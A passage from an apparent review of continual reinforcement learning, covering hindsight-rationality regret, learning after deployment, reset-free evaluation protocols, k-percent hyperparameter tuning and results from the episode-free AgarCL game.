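| The Markov decision process, with the assumption that an agent can return to earlier states | Real situations never recur exactly | A history process, in which the next observation may depend on everything so far |
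| Finished products, such as an optimal policy | A finished policy marks the end of learning | Behaviour in response to experience, with no split between training and testing |
| The expected sum of rewards as the score | Estimating it requires restarts from a comparable state | Hindsight rationality |
| Benchmarks with episodes | They suggest that every environment has resets and a best policy | Benchmarks without resets or a clear Markov state, which they leave to others |

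Hindsight rationality asks whether the agent would have done better, in the situations it actually met, by changing its policy in some systematic way. Such a change is called a deviation, φ, and its regret is

regret(φ) = (1/T) · Σ [ return from step t with φ − return from step t without φ ]

The sum runs over T steps, and both returns are expectations that start from the agent's actual history. The simplest deviation replaces the agent's behavior with one fixed policy. Suppose an agent can expect returns of 5, 6 and 4 at three moments, and "always turn left" would have brought 7, 2 and 3 from the same situations. The regret is (2 − 4 − 1) / 3 = −1, so always turning left would have lowered the expected return by 1 on average. An agent is hindsight rational if the regret vanishes over time for every deviation in a chosen set.

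If an agent acts randomly enough, it can reweight its experience to estimate what a deviation would have earned. But the measure can't be used to rank agents, because two agents end up in different situations. Bowling and Elelimy call this a fair objection and accept that leaderboards may still need ordinary returns.

An agent can have low average regret even if it has done badly. If a robot falls down the stairs on its first day, its average regret could shrink towards zero while a more careful robot cleans the whole house, because no policy could do much from the bottom of the stairs. Staged sub-tasks avoid this problem by putting every agent in the same situations.

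### Learning after release

Most agents stop learning before they are deployed and are retrained only when their performance drops far enough. In a position paper, Behdin and colleagues argue on practical grounds that this wastes information when the agent is too limited to find the best policy and still receives a trustworthy reward after deployment.

One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect reactions to the current model and release an updated one every 1.5 to 2 hours. The updated system showed 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers presumably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. Lyft's system, which has updated itself from live results since 2021, added over $30 million a year in revenue.

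These gains show that continual learning can work in commercial products, but the position paper doesn't compare either system with frequent retraining, so it's unclear whether continual learning does better. Each version of Cursor Tab stays fixed until the next release, so its updates could equally count as retraining on a very short cycle. Behdin and colleagues agree that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people, rather than the agent, usually decide when it happens.

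Safety is the most serious objection. Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, but a policy that keeps changing may develop faults later. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies also become unsafe as the world changes. In their simulated pendulum with a rusting joint, the fixed policy eventually failed while the learning policy kept working. This shows that a fixed policy can be risky, but not that a learning policy is safer. Behdin and colleagues also recommend keeping fallback policies ready in case the learning policy behaves badly.

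Researchers could still use planned sequences of sub-tasks to train or test an agent that must keep learning indefinitely after deployment.

### One life, without resets

Meinert and colleagues turn the criticisms into a protocol with three conditions:

- The agent receives no task identities or boundaries. It may receive instructions, such as a request to fetch something, and it may divide up its experience by itself.
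- It has one uninterrupted life, in which no reset restores an earlier state or undoes the effects of its actions.
- It updates online, so that new experience can change its weights, memory or other internal state while it acts.

An agent can meet one condition and fail the others. For example, 3RL acts without a task identity, but its environments still reset after every episode.

Resets let the agent practise the same opening repeatedly, and they can serve as a cue to consolidate what it has learned. They also spare it the lasting consequences of its mistakes, as when a robot vacuum's battery runs out under the sofa and the simulator puts it back on its dock. A hidden reset can also make a stable world look inconsistent, for example when a used-up resource reappears for no visible reason.

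Tuning also gives away information. A deep Q-network has more than 14 settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the replay buffer, and researchers normally choose them by running the agent for its whole life many times. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their position paper on tuning, proposes tuning on only the first k percent of the life. For a life of n steps, the researcher tries each combination of settings for 0.01 · k · n steps, then runs the agent with the best one for all n steps.

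They tested a deep Q-network with k = 1, which allowed 100,000 steps of tuning for a lifetime of 10 million steps. In one environment, the agent caught falling objects while two entries of its observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. The tuning period included about ten of these swaps, but the agent's performance still collapsed after the first 100,000 steps. The same happened when it balanced a pole under rules that never changed, so the failure does not require an environment shift.

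The tuned learning rates may explain this. For the catching game, tuning chose a learning rate of 0.001 with k = 1 and 0.0001 with k = 100. Fast learning looks best over a short trial but may do damage later. Methods that preserve plasticity performed surprisingly well under the restriction.

Staged benchmarks are open to this criticism when researchers tune on the full sequence, as Lomonaco and colleagues did with CRLMaze. Researchers can fix this without abandoning sub-tasks. Mesbahi and colleagues tuned settings on the first 1% of a staged test in which a four-legged robot switched from walking to running halfway through. The tuned settings beat the defaults early in the walking stage, but the robot learned almost nothing after the switch.

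The protocol is only the first of Meinert and colleagues' ten desirable properties. The others are:

- lasting stability and plasticity
- limited memory and computation
- computation that adapts to the difficulty of the problem
- control over what to sense
- long-term memory, with credit for actions whose effects come late
- learning of useful skills before any reward calls for them
- a model of the world that predicts the effects of actions
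- sensible trade-offs between delay, risk and competing goals
- planning with several overlapping plans

They know of no published agent with all ten properties, though they reviewed only a representative selection of work and call their list opinionated. An agent could learn continually without having every property. They also propose a game to test several of the properties together, but have not yet tested any learning agents in it.

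### AgarCL, a game without episodes

AgarCL, a game that Mohamed and colleagues based on the online game Agar.io, shows how standard algorithms perform without staging. The agent is a round cell in a square arena with 500 food pellets, 10 viruses and 8 computer-controlled opponents that follow fixed rules. A cell grows by swallowing pellets and smaller cells, and the reward is the change in its mass. If a larger cell eats the agent, the agent returns with its starting mass of 25, but nothing else resets, so the opponent keeps the mass it gained.

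The agent's situation changes as it grows. Its speed is

v = 100 / mass^0.439

which is about 24 at a mass of 25 and about 5 at a mass of 1,000. A cell also loses 0.2% of its mass per second. At a mass of 1,000 that is 2 units, so it has to eat two pellets a second just to stay the same size. Its view widens as well, which makes everything on the screen look smaller.

None of this is an environment shift under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, because mass is part of the state and the formula for speed never changes. Mohamed and colleagues likewise say that the game can seem to change, even if its rules are fixed, because the agent sees only part of it.

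They trained three algorithms for 160 million frames, roughly a month of continuous play, with ten runs each. To avoid tuning over this whole period, they reused settings from a shorter and simpler version of the game. The table gives final scores for the full game and for some simpler versions without opponents or viruses. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Version | DQN | PPO | SAC | Human | Random play |
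|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 4 | 8 | 22 | not reported | 0.06 |
| Scattered pellets, no loss of mass, no episodes | 21,402 | 21,970 | 21,997 | 23,000 | 112 |
| Scattered pellets, loss of mass, no episodes | 132 | 4,018 | 0.01 | 7,215 | 0.05 |
| Pellets along a square path, loss of mass, no episodes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 682 | 0 |
| The same path, with episodes | 382 | 398 | 285 | 682 | 0.8 |

All three algorithms failed at the full game. SAC's lead means little, since its score varied by about 11 between runs. The last two rows are more informative because they show how much difficulty resets can hide. The agents learned to follow the path about half as well as a person with episodes, but learned practically nothing without them. Resets put an agent back at the start every 500 steps. Without them, an agent that strays from the path and loses sight of it has to find it again by itself.

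Mohamed and colleagues also tested whether continual learning helps in the game. In an easier version, with about twice as many pellets that regrow five times as fast, they stopped PPO's learning after 32 or 48 million steps. The frozen policies did well at first and then collapsed. This fits the argument that the best agents should never stop learning, but PPO's performance also began to fall before 100 million frames when it kept learning. A frozen policy may also get stuck, as the DQN and SAC agents often did in corners. The paper's main text reports no such collapse with four opponents instead of eight, but this contradicts an appendix, which reports one for the policy frozen at 32 million steps.

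### Finding out why an agent failed

DQN's score of 4 in the full game could result from forgetting, loss of plasticity, poor exploration, or never having learned anything worth forgetting, and the score alone doesn't show which. Meinert and colleagues say that a low score in a rich environment is hard to diagnose without controlled variations and separate measurements of each ability, and that a high score doesn't show which abilities produced it.

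Mohamed and colleagues tried to narrow down the cause by adding three remedies for loss of plasticity to PPO in the easier version. The average score rose from 763 to between 2,074 and 4,234, but the spread between runs was about as large as the averages. In the harder version, they saw little evidence of learning. They conclude that the main obstacles are probably other problems, perhaps exploration and linking actions to distant consequences.

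To investigate further, the researchers divided the game into small problems, such as following a path, outgrowing one opponent or using a virus, and made many of them episodic. Critics of staged sequences therefore still need isolated problems with known conditions to explain failures, but they leave these problems out of the agent's main lifetime.

With a hidden schedule, like the one in Jelly Bean World, the agent learns without interruption, and the researcher still knows when the rules changed. But that experiment measured only the agent's reward, which doesn't distinguish retaining an old skill from relearning it quickly. In a simulator, a researcher could separate the two by copying the agent at intervals and testing the copy under an earlier rule with learning switched off, while the original continues undisturbed. This would measure forgetting without giving the agent any task boundaries,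 but it requires a world that the researcher can copy and return to its old rules.
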